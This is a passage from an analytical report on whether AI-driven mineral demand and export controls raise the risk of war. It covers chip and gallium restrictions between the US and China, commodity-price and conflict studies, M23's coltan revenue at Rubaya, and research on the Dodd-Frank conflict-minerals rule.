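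| | Japan, 1941 | Japan, 1973 | European Union, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other suppliers or substitutes | Almost none | Other oil at a higher price; later, nuclear power and gas | Liquefied gas, coal and lower use |
| Stocks | One and a half to two years | About two months | About three months' average use when full |
| Military stakes | Fuel for a war already under way | Low, with American protection | Low, since armed forces run mainly on oil |
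| What the supplier wanted | Withdrawal from China and Indochina | A change of policy toward Israel | Less support for Ukraine |
| Response | War | Concession, then diversification | Diversification |

Japan's oil stocks would have lasted far longer in 1941 than in 1973, but they did not prevent war. Its navy treated them as a deadline, because a fleet that waited too long would have no fuel to fight with. It mattered more that buyers in 1973 and 2022 could still get energy elsewhere and that their armed forces were not about to run out of fuel. Japan would also have had to concede much more in 1941 than it did in 1973. Goldberg wonders whether Japan's leaders reacted differently because the country had become a democracy, because the world economy had changed, or both.

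The closest parallel for minerals is Japan's loss of Chinese rare earths in 2010, which also led it to diversify its supply. Three or four chosen cases can't show how often embargoes lead to war, but they show that heavy dependence and a sudden cutoff are not enough to cause one.

### Chips for China, minerals for the United States

The United States withholds advanced chips from China, and China restricts exports of the minerals it refines. In *The Weaponized World Economy* (Foreign Affairs), Farrell and Newman argue that the United States is now learning what it is like to have its own methods used against it.

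| Condition for war | China and advanced chips | United States and refined minerals |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy dependence | Yes, for the best AI processors | Yes, for gallium and some rare earths |
| Expected cutoff | Has already lost the best chips, but can still buy ordinary ones | Possible: in November 2026 China extended the suspension of its gallium ban, but only until January 27, 2027 |
| No replacement in time | Partly true | True of new refineries, but stockpiles can buy time |
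| Belief that force would help | Doubtful | No sign of it |

In August 2022 Copeland warned that China relied on Taiwan for more than 90 percent of its high-tech chips. He wrote that if Chinese leaders thought Washington might cut off that supply, they might decide to invade Taiwan before their economy fell behind. Two months later, Washington began blocking sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and China has not invaded Taiwan in the more than four years since.

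This is limited evidence against a simple version of the theory, because the controls left China with access to most other chips. Copeland also expected China to hold back, because an attack would bring sanctions and might destroy the chip plants. A theory that allows for both attack and restraint is difficult to test with one case.

How much China has lost depends partly on how far the controls extend. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described the American policy as a "high fence around a small yard", meaning strict limits on a few militarily useful technologies and open trade in the rest. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds early signs that the second Trump administration is expanding the controls. By Copeland's reasoning, the risk of war depends on whether Beijing believes the controls will stay narrow, and the November 2026 limits on renting computing power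 give it less reason to believe that.

Chinese companies have also found ways to do more with weaker chips, whereas Japan's navy had no comparable way to run its ships on less oil. Nvidia made the H800 processor for China, and it exchanged data with other chips much more slowly than the American version, the H100. According to ICLE, the Chinese developer DeepSeek programmed 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage communication between chips. This left about 15 percent fewer units for other work, a significant but tolerable loss.

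The United States has even less reason to fight over gallium, which it can stockpile cheaply. The more serious danger is that the two governments keep answering each other's restrictions with new ones until both expect to lose far more than chips and gallium.

### Whether dependence restrains both sides

*The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies trade and military conflict between pairs of countries from 1962 to 2014. Because friendly countries trade more anyway, the study uses changes in trade caused by the growth of air freight rather than by politics. Air freight helped some pairs much more than others. Lithuania and Iraq, for example, are 14,000 kilometers apart by sea but less than 3,000 by air, while Germany and Norway already had a short sea route.

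CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* cites a study, co-authored by one of its writers, which found that a doubling of trade reduced the probability of military conflict by about 30 percent. A pair of countries with a 1 percent chance of conflict in a given year would have about a 0.7 percent chance if their trade doubled. This is an average over many countries and goods, so it may not hold for two great powers or for a single critical material.

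*The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig, 2025) models the leaders of the United States and China negotiating over a dispute. The leader who admits to the higher cost of war has to make a concession, so both have a reason to understate their costs. If they understate them too much, the talks fail and war follows. When trade makes war more expensive for both, the talks are more likely to succeed.

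In the model, a war would reduce each country's consumption by about 14 percent. Trade ties account for only about 1.3 percentage points of the American loss, and physical damage for most of the rest. If the United States raised the cost of importing Chinese goods by 25 percent, those imports would fall by about two-thirds and the chance of settling a dispute peacefully would drop by about 3 percentage points. But the economists assumed that this chance started at 100 percent because they had no reliable way to measure it. The model also takes the original dispute as given, so it leaves out disputes that begin with a cutoff, which are Copeland's main concern.

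In *Can sanctions deter wars?*, the same economists, Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026), applied the model to Russia and Ukraine. They found that Ukraine's shift away from trade with Russia after 2014 reduced its potential economic losses from a war but made conflict more likely.

These results justify caution about broad decoupling, but not about finding other sources of gallium. American industry spends about $11 million a year on gallium metal, compared with more than $400 billion of annual trade in goods with China. Even if all the metal came from China, replacing it would reduce that trade by about 0.003 percent. This would have a negligible effect on either country's willingness to fight, and it would give American leaders less reason to fear an embargo. CSIS likewise accepts that narrow efforts to reduce concentration can make sense.

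Diversification could still alarm the supplier. Copeland suggests that Russia's fear of losing its energy leverage over Ukraine and Europe reinforced Putin's decision to invade in 2022, though Copeland considers security and imperial ambition more important. China might similarly expect harsher chip controls once the United States no longer needs its minerals. Pottinger (2023), in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, asks whether the United States and its partners should use limits on chipmaking tools to prolong China's reliance on imported chips. That would give China more to lose in a war, but it would also confirm that Washington wants to hold China back.

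Grinberg's *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce* finds that opponents in most great-power wars since 1854 kept some trade going. During the First World War, Britain licensed imports of German hosiery needles because its textile industry couldn't do without them. Russian gas flowed through Ukrainian pipelines for nearly three years after the 2022 invasion. If leaders know that some trade may survive a war, the prospect of losing trade will restrain them less, but they will also have less reason to fear a total cutoff.

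No published study appears to have tested whether losing access to minerals makes war between states more likely. Feng and colleagues measured trade as a whole, and there have been too few mineral embargoes for a similar analysis. Copeland says nobody can accurately measure what leaders expect, because no one surveys them. *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, which tracks hostile events between countries each month, finds that over the past decade governments have increasingly used economic coercion instead of military confrontation. This trend could mean embargoes are replacing some uses of force, but it doesn't show whether a particular embargo makes war more or less likely.

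### Denying minerals to arms makers in a crisis

A mineral cutoff is more likely to worsen a crisis that began for another reason than to start one. Missiles, radars and aircraft contain rare-earth magnets and gallium chips, and Zhiyenbayev (2025) warns in *Securing the New Resource Frontier* that export bans could disrupt defense supply chains. Researchers quoted in IDS's *Military drivers of critical minerals extraction* say that few studies have looked at how such disruptions affect armed forces.

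Suppose a navy has 1,000 missiles, receives 50 new ones a month and would fire 200 a month in a war. Its missiles would last:

1,000 ÷ (200 − 50) ≈ 6.7 months

If a lack of magnets stopped weapons production on the first day of a war, the existing weapons would last five months. They would probably last longer in practice, because factories have parts in stock. A cutoff would therefore matter little in a war of a few weeks but could matter a great deal in a long one. A government that expected a long war might decide to act before its weapons ran low, as Japan did with its oil. Or it might become more cautious, which could encourage its opponent.

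Grinberg argues that governments at war first cut off the goods that would help the enemy soonest. By that logic, a state expecting a short war could safely keep selling raw gallium, which takes months to become a working radar. China has barred dual-use exports to American military users since 2024, which suggests it is preparing for a long rivalry.

The timing of a new export ban could also cause alarm. *Trump's Taiwan Gamble* (Messingschlager, 2026) argues that the main danger around Taiwan is Chinese pressure that leaves leaders less time to decide. If China stopped all mineral exports to the United States during a military exercise near the island, American officials would have to judge quickly whether China was bargaining or preparing to attack. They could judge more calmly if weapons factories already held a year's supply of magnets and gallium.

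## Do mineral prices cause civil war?

When the price of a mineral rises, its mines become more valuable to everyone nearby, including armed groups. In Africa, higher mineral prices have led to more riots and attacks on civilians around mines and, less clearly, to more battles. There is little evidence that higher prices start civil wars. AI probably adds too little to mineral demand to change the risk much.

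### Three ways prices could affect fighting

A higher mineral price gives armed groups more reason to fight over a mine. Two Arab tribes in Darfur, the Rizeigat and the Bani Hussein, fought over the Jebel Amer gold mine in 2013. Berman, Couttenier and colleagues (2017), in *This mine is mine!*, report that the fighting killed more than 800 people and displaced about 150,000. A higher price can also give rebels more reason to seize the state, since whoever governs collects the taxes and royalties. But a government can spend the same revenue on soldiers or on buying off its opponents, which might prevent a rebellion.

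A higher price can also raise wages, and people with good jobs have less reason to join an armed group. Economists call the wages a fighter gives up the opportunity cost of fighting. This effect is strongest for labor-intensive goods, such as coffee, because much of the money goes to workers. Oil production is capital-intensive, so a higher oil price creates few jobs but leaves more money to steal. Dube and Vargas, in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, found both effects in Colombia. When coffee prices collapsed in the late 1990s, wages fell and violence rose most in the coffee-growing areas. When oil prices rose, violence increased in the oil region, where local governments had more revenue for armed groups to seize.

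Finally, minerals can pay for a rebellion. UNITA, a rebel movement in Angola, financed its war partly with diamonds. Diamonds from riverbeds are very lootable, meaning that armed groups can extract, carry and sell them with little capital or skill. The deposits are also hard to guard because they cover large areas.

The three mechanisms predict different effects from a price rise:

| Good | Richer prize | Better wages | Loot |
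|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-intensive crops | More conflict | Less | No effect |
| Minerals dug by hand | More | Less | More |
| Minerals from industrial mines | More | More, because there are few new jobs | No effect |
| Oil and gas | More | More, because there are few new jobs | More if rebels can tap pipelines |

In theory, higher prices for minerals dug by hand, which researchers call artisanal minerals, could either raise or lower the risk of conflict. These minerals are easy to loot, but mining them also employs many people. The World Bank estimates that small-scale and artisanal mines employ more than 26 million people in East and South Asia and another 14 million in Africa and Latin America.

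### What 46 natural experiments found

For their meta-analysis *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2021) started with 3,346 studies, found 376 that related commodity prices to armed conflict within states, and kept the 46 that could best separate the effect of prices from other causes.

The 46 studies are natural experiments. World prices usually change for reasons that have nothing to do with a particular district, so researchers can compare districts that produce a commodity with districts that don't. Suppose the price of tin doubles. The share of tin-mining districts with fighting rises from 10 to 14 percent, while the share of other districts with fighting rises from 5 to 6 percent. The estimated effect is:

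(14 − 10) − (6 − 5) = 3 percentage points

This removes lasting differences between districts, as well as anything that affected all of them in the same year.

The studies used different currencies and different measures of conflict. Some counted battles or deaths, while others recorded only whether fighting started or was under way. To compare them, Blair and colleagues converted each result to a common unit:

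standardized effect = original effect × (standard deviation of price ÷ standard deviation of conflict)

A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average. An effect of 0.01 means that when the price rises by one standard deviation, conflict rises by a hundredth of a standard deviation. These standard deviations measure the variation that remains after removing lasting differences between places and changes common to all places.

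Blair, Christensen and Rudkin had enough data to convert 88 estimates from 37 studies. The coefficients below come from their working paper (2020). The abstract of the published article reports the same 46 experiments and pattern of results.

| Commodity | Estimates | Average of these studies | Average if true effects differ between studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 88 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| Agriculture | 45 | −0.021 (significant) | −0.009 |
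| Artisanal minerals | 16 | 0.004 (significant) | 0.004 |
| Commercial minerals | 4 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| Oil and gas | 13 | 0.010 (significant) | 0.010 (significant) |
| Mixed baskets | 10 | 0.004 | 0.006 |

"Significant" here means that chance alone would produce an effect this large less than 5 percent of the time. The last column is a better guide to places that nobody has studied, but its estimates are less certain.

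Prices have no average effect on conflict because the effects of different goods cancel out. Higher oil prices increase conflict, while higher farm prices generally reduce it. One exception is bananas in the Philippines. One of the studies found that higher banana prices there increased conflict only where large plantations grew the fruit, which fits the wage mechanism.

The coefficients look tiny partly because most places in such studies produce none of the commodity, so its price can explain little of the overall variation in conflict. The effect can be much larger in places that do. Blair and colleagues calculate that, with an oil coefficient of 0.010, a 116 percent rise in the oil price, as happened between 1998 and 2000, would increase paramilitary attacks in Colombia's oil-producing areas by about 16 percent. By the same method, a 191 percent rise in coffee prices would reduce attacks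 in coffee-growing areas of Peru and Colombia by 55 percent.

The artisanal result is weaker than it looks, because ten of the 16 estimates are about the Democratic Republic of the Congo and eight of those ten come from a single study. The effect also stops being statistically significant when the most precise estimates, including one from a study of diamonds, get less weight.

The evidence on commercial minerals is weaker still, because it comes from only four estimates, two of them about diamonds. The coefficient is near zero, but that doesn't show that industrial mines are safe. Blair and colleagues suggest that rebels may leave commercial mines alone because such mines are hard for them to run, but they warn against reading much into so few estimates.

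### Violence around African mines

One of those four estimates comes from Berman and colleagues, who found a substantial effect. They divided Africa into more than 10,000 squares, each about 55 kilometers wide. For every year from 1997 to 2010, they recorded whether each square had an active mine and whether any political violence or protest took place there. Their main analysis covers 12 minerals, including copper, gold, tin and platinum.

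Squares with mines had more conflict to begin with, but that could be because mines are often in poor or badly governed areas. Berman and colleagues therefore looked at what happened in the same square as the world price of its main mineral changed, and compared it with other squares in the same country and year. They found:

change in the probability of conflict = 0.072 × change in the natural logarithm of the price

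If prices rise by one standard deviation, which slightly more than doubles them, the chance of at least one conflict event in a square with mines during a year rises from 16.9 to 22.5 percent. As a check, the economists randomly assigned other minerals' prices to the squares 1,000 times, and the effect disappeared.

Most of the increase was in riots and protests (a coefficient of 0.044) and violence against civilians (0.040), rather than battles (0.016). When the economists included squares whose mines operated for only part of the period, the effect on battles fell to 0.002, too small to distinguish from zero, but the other two effects remained.

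Counting the battles may still understate their importance, because a captured mine can pay for fighting elsewhere. Berman and colleagues found that after a rebel group conquered a mining area, its fighting in later years roughly tripled. This estimate is less certain than the one for prices, because few such conquests took place. When the price of minerals from a rebel group's ethnic homeland rose, the group also fought more, including outside that homeland.

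These data mostly cover large mines, which should be hard for rebels to loot. But rebels can also profit from a mine by extorting money from the company that runs it. Berman and colleagues found that the violence was mainly associated with foreign-owned mines, and that there was less of it at those whose owners followed corporate social responsibility standards.

The share of Africa's violence that rising mineral prices explain depends on how countries are weighted. Mineral prices almost tripled between 1997 and 2010, and according to the study's summary, the increase might explain up to a quarter of the average level of violence across African countries. That average gives Mauritania, which had few conflict events, the same weight as Congo, which had many. If every event counts equally, higher prices explain only 3.5 to 7.7 percent of the violence across the continent.

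The method also cannot measure effects on a whole country, such as those of a government using mining revenue to strengthen its army, because Berman and colleagues compared squares within the same country and year. Their results show that higher prices bring more violence to mining areas, but not whether higher prices make a country more likely to have a civil war.

### Why other studies disagree

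Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, studied the onset of civil wars in 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007, counting only conflicts that killed at least 1,000 people in battle in a calendar year. Price changes for minerals, metals, oil and gas mostly had no significant effect on whether such a war began. However, Ciccone combined all these goods in one index, so the study could have missed an effect from hand-dug minerals.

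Ciccone found that a rise of one standard deviation in the price of farm goods reduced the risk of a civil war starting by about 30 percent. An earlier study using the same data had found no significant effect. The results differed because the earlier study kept updating the weight of each export in its price index, while Ciccone kept the weights fixed. If farmers expect a war and stop growing coffee, coffee's updated weight falls, and the index then mixes the effect of prices with the effect of approaching war.

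William O'Brochta's 2019 meta-analysis found no overall relationship between natural resources and conflict. This seems to contradict Blair and colleagues, but the two analyses have no studies in common because O'Brochta left out research on commodity prices. Most of the studies O'Brochta included compare conflict in places with more and fewer resources. Those places also differ in many other ways, which makes the effect of resources hard to isolate. O'Brochta also did not exclude studies with weaker designs.

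The findings of Denly, Findley and colleagues (2022), in *Do Natural Resources Really Cause Civil Conflict?*, are harder to reconcile with a general rule. They mapped 197 resources in Africa, the Middle East, Asia, Latin America and Europe, and estimated their value in each place. More valuable resources went with more conflict in some of their analyses, but the strongest evidence was limited to Africa. In Latin America, they went with less conflict, which is a good reason not to apply the African estimate to a copper mine in Chile or Peru.

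There is good evidence that higher mineral prices increase violence around some African mines, weaker evidence that they increase it around artisanal mines worldwide, and very little evidence that they start civil wars.

### Protests and disputes over critical minerals

Few of these studies cover the minerals most distinctive of AI hardware. Berman and colleagues had no price data for cobalt, lithium or tungsten, and left tantalum out of their main analysis, though adding it changed the results little. They did not include gallium or germanium. *Green Minerals and Armed Conflict*, a conference abstract, describes a study that would help fill this gap by comparing places before and after rare-earth mines open.

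Reviews of critical minerals link mining to local conflict more than to civil war. *The renewable energy transition, critical minerals, and conflict risks* (Ide, 2026) concludes that mining the minerals used in renewable energy raises the risk of several types of conflict. In a brief for the European Commission, von Uexkull, Buhaug and Schvitz (2026) link critical-mineral mining to low-intensity conflict but think it unlikely to repeat the patterns seen with oil and diamonds.

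*Critical Minerals and Conflict* (Couttenier and Rohner, 2025) describes the scramble for these minerals as a risk, but also the move to renewable energy as a chance for peace. One likely reason for hope is that using less oil makes oil less valuable, and oil has a clearer link to conflict than these minerals do. AI offers no such benefit by itself, because a new data center adds to energy demand instead of replacing oil.

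*Scale of global mining conflicts threaten clean energy transition, experts warn* (Institute of Development Studies, 2025) reports more than 36,000 mining-related conflict events at 4,293 locations between 2015 and 2022, or about one event per location per year. "Conflict" here covers everything from verbal disputes to outbreaks of violence. Just over 60 percent of the conflicts involved entrenched disputes, with protests, blockades or violence.

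The institute gives no separate figure for armed conflict, but armed conflict must be a small part of the total. In these disputes, local people oppose mining companies and governments, often over pollution, health or fairness. The disputes are as common in rich countries such as Canada and Australia as in poor ones. The count appears to come from *Civic Power in Mining Conflicts* (Marin and Palazzo, 2025), which used GDELT, a database that automatically identifies events in news reports. A mine with more press coverage may therefore seem to have more conflict.

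These disputes can still interrupt supply. The institute reports that local resistance has led companies to suspend $25 billion of mining investment in Chile, the largest copper producer. Disputes can also turn violent, especially when companies or governments ignore or suppress complaints. XCEPT's *Climate mitigation wars?*, a project led by Ide, is comparing 41 cases in 25 countries to learn why some escalate.

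### From AI demand to violence: a worked estimate

To estimate AI's effect on violence, one has to work out how far it raises prices and then how far prices raise violence. Suppose AI adds 5 percent to world demand for a mineral. If the elasticity of supply is 0.3, producers sell 0.3 percent more for every 1 percent rise in price. If the elasticity of demand is 0.2, buyers cut their purchases by 0.2 percent. The price rises until supply and demand match again:

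0.3 × price rise = 5 percent − 0.2 × price rise

price rise = 5 percent ÷ (0.3 + 0.2) = 10 percent

Producers then sell 3 percent more, and higher prices cut purchases by 2 percent. Using Berman and colleagues' coefficient, the extra risk of conflict in a mining square is:

0.072 × ln(1.10) ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points

The annual chance of at least one event would rise from 16.9 to 17.6 percent. For battles alone, the increase would be about 0.15 percentage points.

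In Berman and colleagues' data, about 30 squares mainly produced copper. If AI raised the copper price by 10 percent, about one more of those squares would have a conflict event, possibly a protest, every five years.

The result changes with the assumptions about the market:

| Case | Extra demand | Elasticity of supply | Elasticity of demand | Price rise | Added risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
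| Main example | 5% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 10% | 0.7 |
| Producers and buyers barely respond | 5% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25% | 1.6 |
| Both have several years to respond | 5% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.3% | 0.2 |
| AI's likely share of copper demand in 2030 | 1.3% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.6% | 0.2 |

The copper case, the most realistic for a mineral that AI uses in bulk, would add one affected copper square about every 18 years.

The estimate rests on several assumptions:

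- All of AI's demand is additional. In practice, AI companies may outbid other buyers or use data centers that someone would have built anyway.
- The elasticities are right. They are invented, though low values are plausible over a year or two.
- Local mines receive the full increase in the world price. Taxes, traders and long-term contracts can all prevent this.
- The relationship found between 1997 and 2010 still holds and applies to the mineral in question, even if it was not in the study.
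- A small, lasting price rise has the same proportional effect as the large swings in the data.
- Nothing else changes, such as the number of mines, the strength of the army or what rebels do with the money.

The estimate could be too low if new mines open, because more places would be at risk, or if rebels capture a mine and use the revenue to fight elsewhere. But the African coefficient is probably too high for Latin America.

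The meta-analysis finds a smaller effect for artisanal (hand-dug) minerals, with a coefficient of 0.004. If the conversion that Blair and colleagues used for Colombian oil also applies to these minerals, a 10 percent price rise would mean about 0.8 percent more attacks, compared with a 4 percent increase in the chance of conflict in the main example. Both figures are small, though nobody has tested whether the conversion applies here.

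AI is also only one source of higher prices. Lehnen and Cotula (2026) point out in *Energy-defence-AI convergence spurs demand for critical minerals* that the energy and defense industries are driving demand as well. If all three together doubled the price of a mineral, the risk for people living near the mine would rise by about 5 percentage points, and AI would be responsible for part of that increase.

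### Which AI minerals armed groups can loot

A mineral's lootability depends on its production process as well as its price. Gallium is worth hundreds of dollars a kilogram and is easy to carry, but rebels who captured a bauxite mine could not extract it without an alumina refinery. The gallium in a ton of bauxite is also worth only about $29 at the 2025 American import price.

| Lootability | Minerals | Reason |
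|---|---|---|
| High | Gold, tantalum, tin and tungsten from hand-dug mines | Miners need only simple tools, and small loads of gold or concentrated ore are worth smuggling |
| Medium | Cobalt and copper from hand-dug mines, heavy rare earths from clay | Extraction takes little capital, but sellers need trucks, chemicals or specialized buyers |
| Low | Copper and palladium from industrial mines, graphite, high-purity quartz | Production takes heavy machinery or complex processing, though armed groups may extort money from the owners |
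| Almost none | Gallium, germanium, indium, hafnium, silicon metal, helium, neon | Production takes a large industrial plant |

The same metal can appear in more than one row. Blair and colleagues likewise classified copper, gold, tin and tantalum as artisanal in some studies and commercial in others, depending on how people mined them.

AI seems to account for the largest share of demand for minerals that are hard to loot. Data centers may need up to a tenth of the world's gallium, but a higher gallium price would give rebels nothing to steal. AI hardware uses a far smaller share of the minerals that are easiest to loot, such as tantalum. A standard server contains 0.3 grams of tantalum, so a million servers contain about 300 kilograms, while the world mines more than 2,000 tons a year. Even if AI servers contained 50 times as much, a million of them would use less than 1 percent of a year's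 output.

AI companies may account for too small a share of the tantalum and tin markets to have much effect on prices. Some of the money they spend on hardware may still reach armed groups, most plausibly through mines those groups control in eastern Congo and northern Myanmar.

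## Armed groups and mines in eastern Congo and northern Myanmar

Two rebel groups control mines that supply materials for AI hardware. M23, which Rwanda backs, holds the Rubaya mines in eastern Congo, a major source of tantalum for capacitors and chip wiring. In northern Myanmar, the Kachin Independence Army (KIA) holds clay mines that supply dysprosium and terbium for heat-resistant magnets. Both groups took up arms years before they captured these mines, but the mines now help pay for their wars.

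### From a pit at Rubaya to a capacitor

Coltan, short for columbite-tantalite, is an ore of niobium and tantalum. Miners at Rubaya dig it by hand from hillside pits and wash away the lighter soil, which leaves a heavy dark sand. Porters and traders take the sand to exporters, who ship it to smelters abroad, many of them in China. The smelters dissolve the sand in hydrofluoric acid, separate the tantalum from the niobium, and turn the tantalum into metal powder. Capacitor makers buy some of the powder, and other factories make some into sputtering targets for chipmakers.

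A smelter can mix ore from several countries in one batch, so nobody can tell from a finished capacitor where its tantalum came from. Buyers have to trace the ore before it reaches the smelter. According to *RDC*, a June 2026 report carried by allAfrica, the campaign group Global Witness investigated exports from Rubaya for a year and concluded that thousands of tons of coltan from there had entered the supply chains of large technology and car companies.

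### How armed groups tax coltan and gold

In 2000, processing companies rushed to buy coltan because Sony was about to release the PlayStation 2, which used it. The price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram, then collapsed at the end of the year. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2020) uses this boom and a later rise in gold prices to study what armed groups do when a mineral becomes more valuable.

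His team interviewed households and local experts to reconstruct the history of 239 villages and their 411 mining sites since 1995. He then compared places with coltan, gold or neither as world prices changed. In a 2018 manuscript of the article, he reports that the share of coltan-mining areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points in 2000, compared with about 25 points in gold-mining areas.

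Many armed groups then settled at the coltan mines, taxed the ore on its way out and provided security. The economist Mancur Olson called such a group a stationary bandit. Because it expects to tax people for years, it has a reason to protect them and let them keep working, while a group that robs them once has no reason to leave them anything.

Gold is much easier to hide than coltan. At the average prices in the study, $1,000 worth of coltan weighed more than 7 kilograms, while $1,000 worth of gold weighed about 57 grams. Miners sometimes swallowed their gold to smuggle it out. When gold prices rose, armed groups therefore settled in the villages where miners' families lived, on average a ten-hour walk from the mines. They sold work permits and taxed households and markets.

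Sánchez de la Sierra combined measures of armed groups' taxation, control and protection into an index. Doubling the world coltan price raised the index at coltan mines by 0.16 standard deviations. Doubling the gold price raised a similar index in gold-mining villages by 0.33. The coltan effect was concentrated near airstrips, because traders usually flew the ore out.

Households did better under a local militia or an army unit than with no armed group in charge, but not under groups with foreign ties. He counts M23 among the groups with foreign ties, which together carried out 60 percent of the 931 attacks on villages that his team recorded. People's memories of events a decade earlier are imperfect, so the exact figures are less reliable than the contrast between coltan and gold.

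### M23 and the money from Rubaya

M23 captured Goma, the largest city in the region, in 2012, but Congolese and UN forces defeated it the following year. It began fighting again in November 2021 and took Rubaya at the end of April 2024. A UN official first estimated that the mines brought it $300,000 a month. UN experts later raised the figure to at least $800,000, and estimated that about 120 tons of coltan a month went to Rwanda. If M23 taxed only that ore, it collected:

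$800,000 ÷ 120,000 kilograms ≈ $6.70 per kilogram

That comes to $9.6 million a year. The figure of 120 tons a month is consistent with Amnesty International's estimate that Rubaya produces about 15 percent of the world's coltan. If tantalum makes up a quarter of the washed ore's weight, that would be 360 tons of the metal a year, about a sixth of world output.

In September 2026, Amnesty accused M23 of abuses at Rubaya and at Lomera, a gold mine farther south. It interviewed 26 people about events between January 2025 and March 2026 and documented the deaths of 18 miners, ten of whom were allegedly beaten to death (Boechat 2026, *Amnesty alleges killings and torture at M23-controlled mines in eastern DR Congo*). Mining at Rubaya is also dangerous in itself. A landslide in January 2026 killed about 200 people, and a collapse in March killed at least 200 more.

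Amnesty also said that M23 had trafficked gold and coltan to Rwanda, and that this might amount to the war crime of pillage (allAfrica, *Congo-Kinshasa*, 2026). Rwanda has denied supporting M23 or profiting from Congolese minerals. But UN experts have documented that Rwandan troops supplied M23 and fought in Congo, and State Department officials think M23 would fail without Rwanda's help.

### What started the war and what pays for it

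The war in eastern Congo has roots in the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. About a million Rwandans then fled to eastern Congo, including some who had organized the killing. Rwanda still considers their successors, a militia called the FDLR, a threat. M23 says it is defending Congolese Tutsis from the FDLR and other Hutu groups. UN experts attribute M23's return in 2021 partly to Congo's slow progress in carrying out the agreement that ended the group's first rebellion.

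Experts interviewed for GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) said that armed groups often form because of grievances and that minerals mainly sustain the fighting. The timing at Rubaya fits this view, since M23 had been fighting for two and a half years before it took the mines there. Revenue from the mines therefore cannot have started the rebellion.

Minerals may still be one of Rwanda's reasons for supporting M23. Rwanda has long been the main exporter of tantalum, tin and tungsten smuggled out of Congo, and its army seized Congolese mines during the wars of the 1990s. The experts listed resource exploitation among Rwanda's motives, along with competition with Uganda.

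M23 would also have other income if it lost Rubaya. It taxes households, crops and goods. In 2022 it collected an average of $27,000 a month from people carrying goods across one border post, about 3 percent of what it later made from Rubaya. However, M23 recaptured Goma in January 2025 and captured Bukavu, another provincial capital, in February, so it can now tax two cities as well. Armed groups elsewhere in the region have made money from timber, charcoal, kidnapping and roadblocks.

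### The agreements with the United States

Congo and Rwanda signed a peace agreement in Washington in June 2025, and their presidents confirmed it there in December. Congo promised to act against the FDLR, and Rwanda promised to end what it calls its "defensive measures" in Congo. The two countries also agreed to work toward legal cross-border trade in minerals. If Rwanda could earn money from refining ore that Congo exported legally, it would have less reason to protect smugglers.

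In December 2025 the United States and Congo also signed a partnership that gives American investors preferential access to some Congolese mining projects. Congo hoped this would give Washington a reason to help the Congolese government regain control of the east, much as Ukraine had hoped its own minerals deal would secure American support.

But M23 was not a party to the Washington agreements. It negotiated separately with Congo in Qatar. Less than a week after the presidents' ceremony, it captured the city of Uvira, though it later withdrew. M23 and its allies still controlled Rubaya in June 2026. While they do, a mining company can't safely invest there, even with rights granted by the Congolese government.

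### The American law on conflict minerals

Congress tried to cut off armed groups' mineral revenue in 2010. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act makes companies listed on American stock exchanges report whether their products contain tantalum, tin, tungsten or gold from Congo or its neighbors. The law does not ban these minerals. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted the reporting rules in 2012, and companies filed their first reports in 2014.

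Congo's president banned small-scale mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. Two electronics industry groups, whose members included Apple, HP and Dell, then stopped buying from smelters that couldn't show their minerals were free of links to conflict. Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had bought up to 80 percent of eastern Congo's tin, left the country. The result was close to an embargo on tantalum, tin and tungsten (often called the 3Ts), but gold traders could carry on smuggling.

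*Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (Parker and Vadheim, 2017) uses Olson's idea to explain why this could increase violence. Suppose an armed group can loot a village for $10,000 or leave it alone and collect $1,000 a month from its mine. Leaving it alone earns more if the group expects to hold the mine for more than ten months. If an embargo halves the mine's output, the break-even time rises to 20 months, and looting becomes more attractive. The group might also try to capture a gold mine from someone else.

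They compared territories covered by the policy with other territories in eastern Congo, before and after July 2010. Looting of civilians more than doubled, and battles shifted toward gold-mining areas. Their data covered only 659 mines. It also ended in 2012, so the violence might have been temporary, and the policy might have weakened armed groups later.

Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018), in *More legislation, more violence?*, tested this by extending the data to 2015 and including 2,282 mines. Before the law, a territory in the policy area had a 12.7 percent chance of a battle in any month. Afterward, every ten gold mines in a territory raised that chance by 1.2 percentage points. The average territory in the policy area had 46.8 gold mines:

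4.68 × 1.2 ≈ 5.6 percentage points

5.6 ÷ 12.7 ≈ 44 percent

Estimated by the same method, looting rose by 51 percent and violence against civilians by 28 percent. Looting seemed to fall where there were more 3T mines, but the evidence for this was weak.

| Study | Period | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim | 2004–2012 | Territories inside and outside the policy area | More looting, and more battles near gold mines |
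| Stoop and colleagues | 2004–2015 | The same, with more than three times as many mines | More violence, concentrated near gold mines |
| Bloem | To 2016 | Congo and its neighbors, before and after the law | Conflict roughly doubled in Congo, with no clear effect across all covered countries |
| Baik and colleagues | 2010–2019 | Before and after the first company reports in 2014 | More violence near gold mines, less near 3T mines |
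| GAO | 2004–2022 | Territories more and less exposed to the policy | No overall reduction, and a spread of violence near gold mines |

In *Good Intentions Gone Bad?*, Bloem (2023) looked beyond Congo because the law also covers its neighbors and because comparing territories within Congo can miss violence that moves between them. He found that suspending enforcement would be unlikely to reduce conflict in Congo. Armed groups that have moved to gold mines would not necessarily return to the mines they left.

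Baik, Even-Tov, Han and colleagues (2024) found the most favorable result in *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*, with less violence in areas with 3T mines after companies began reporting. Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues (2026) object in *The Dodd-Frank Act’s Persistent Effect on Violence* that buyers had already reacted to the law in 2010. If so, Baik and colleagues compared two periods under the law and have no data from before it.

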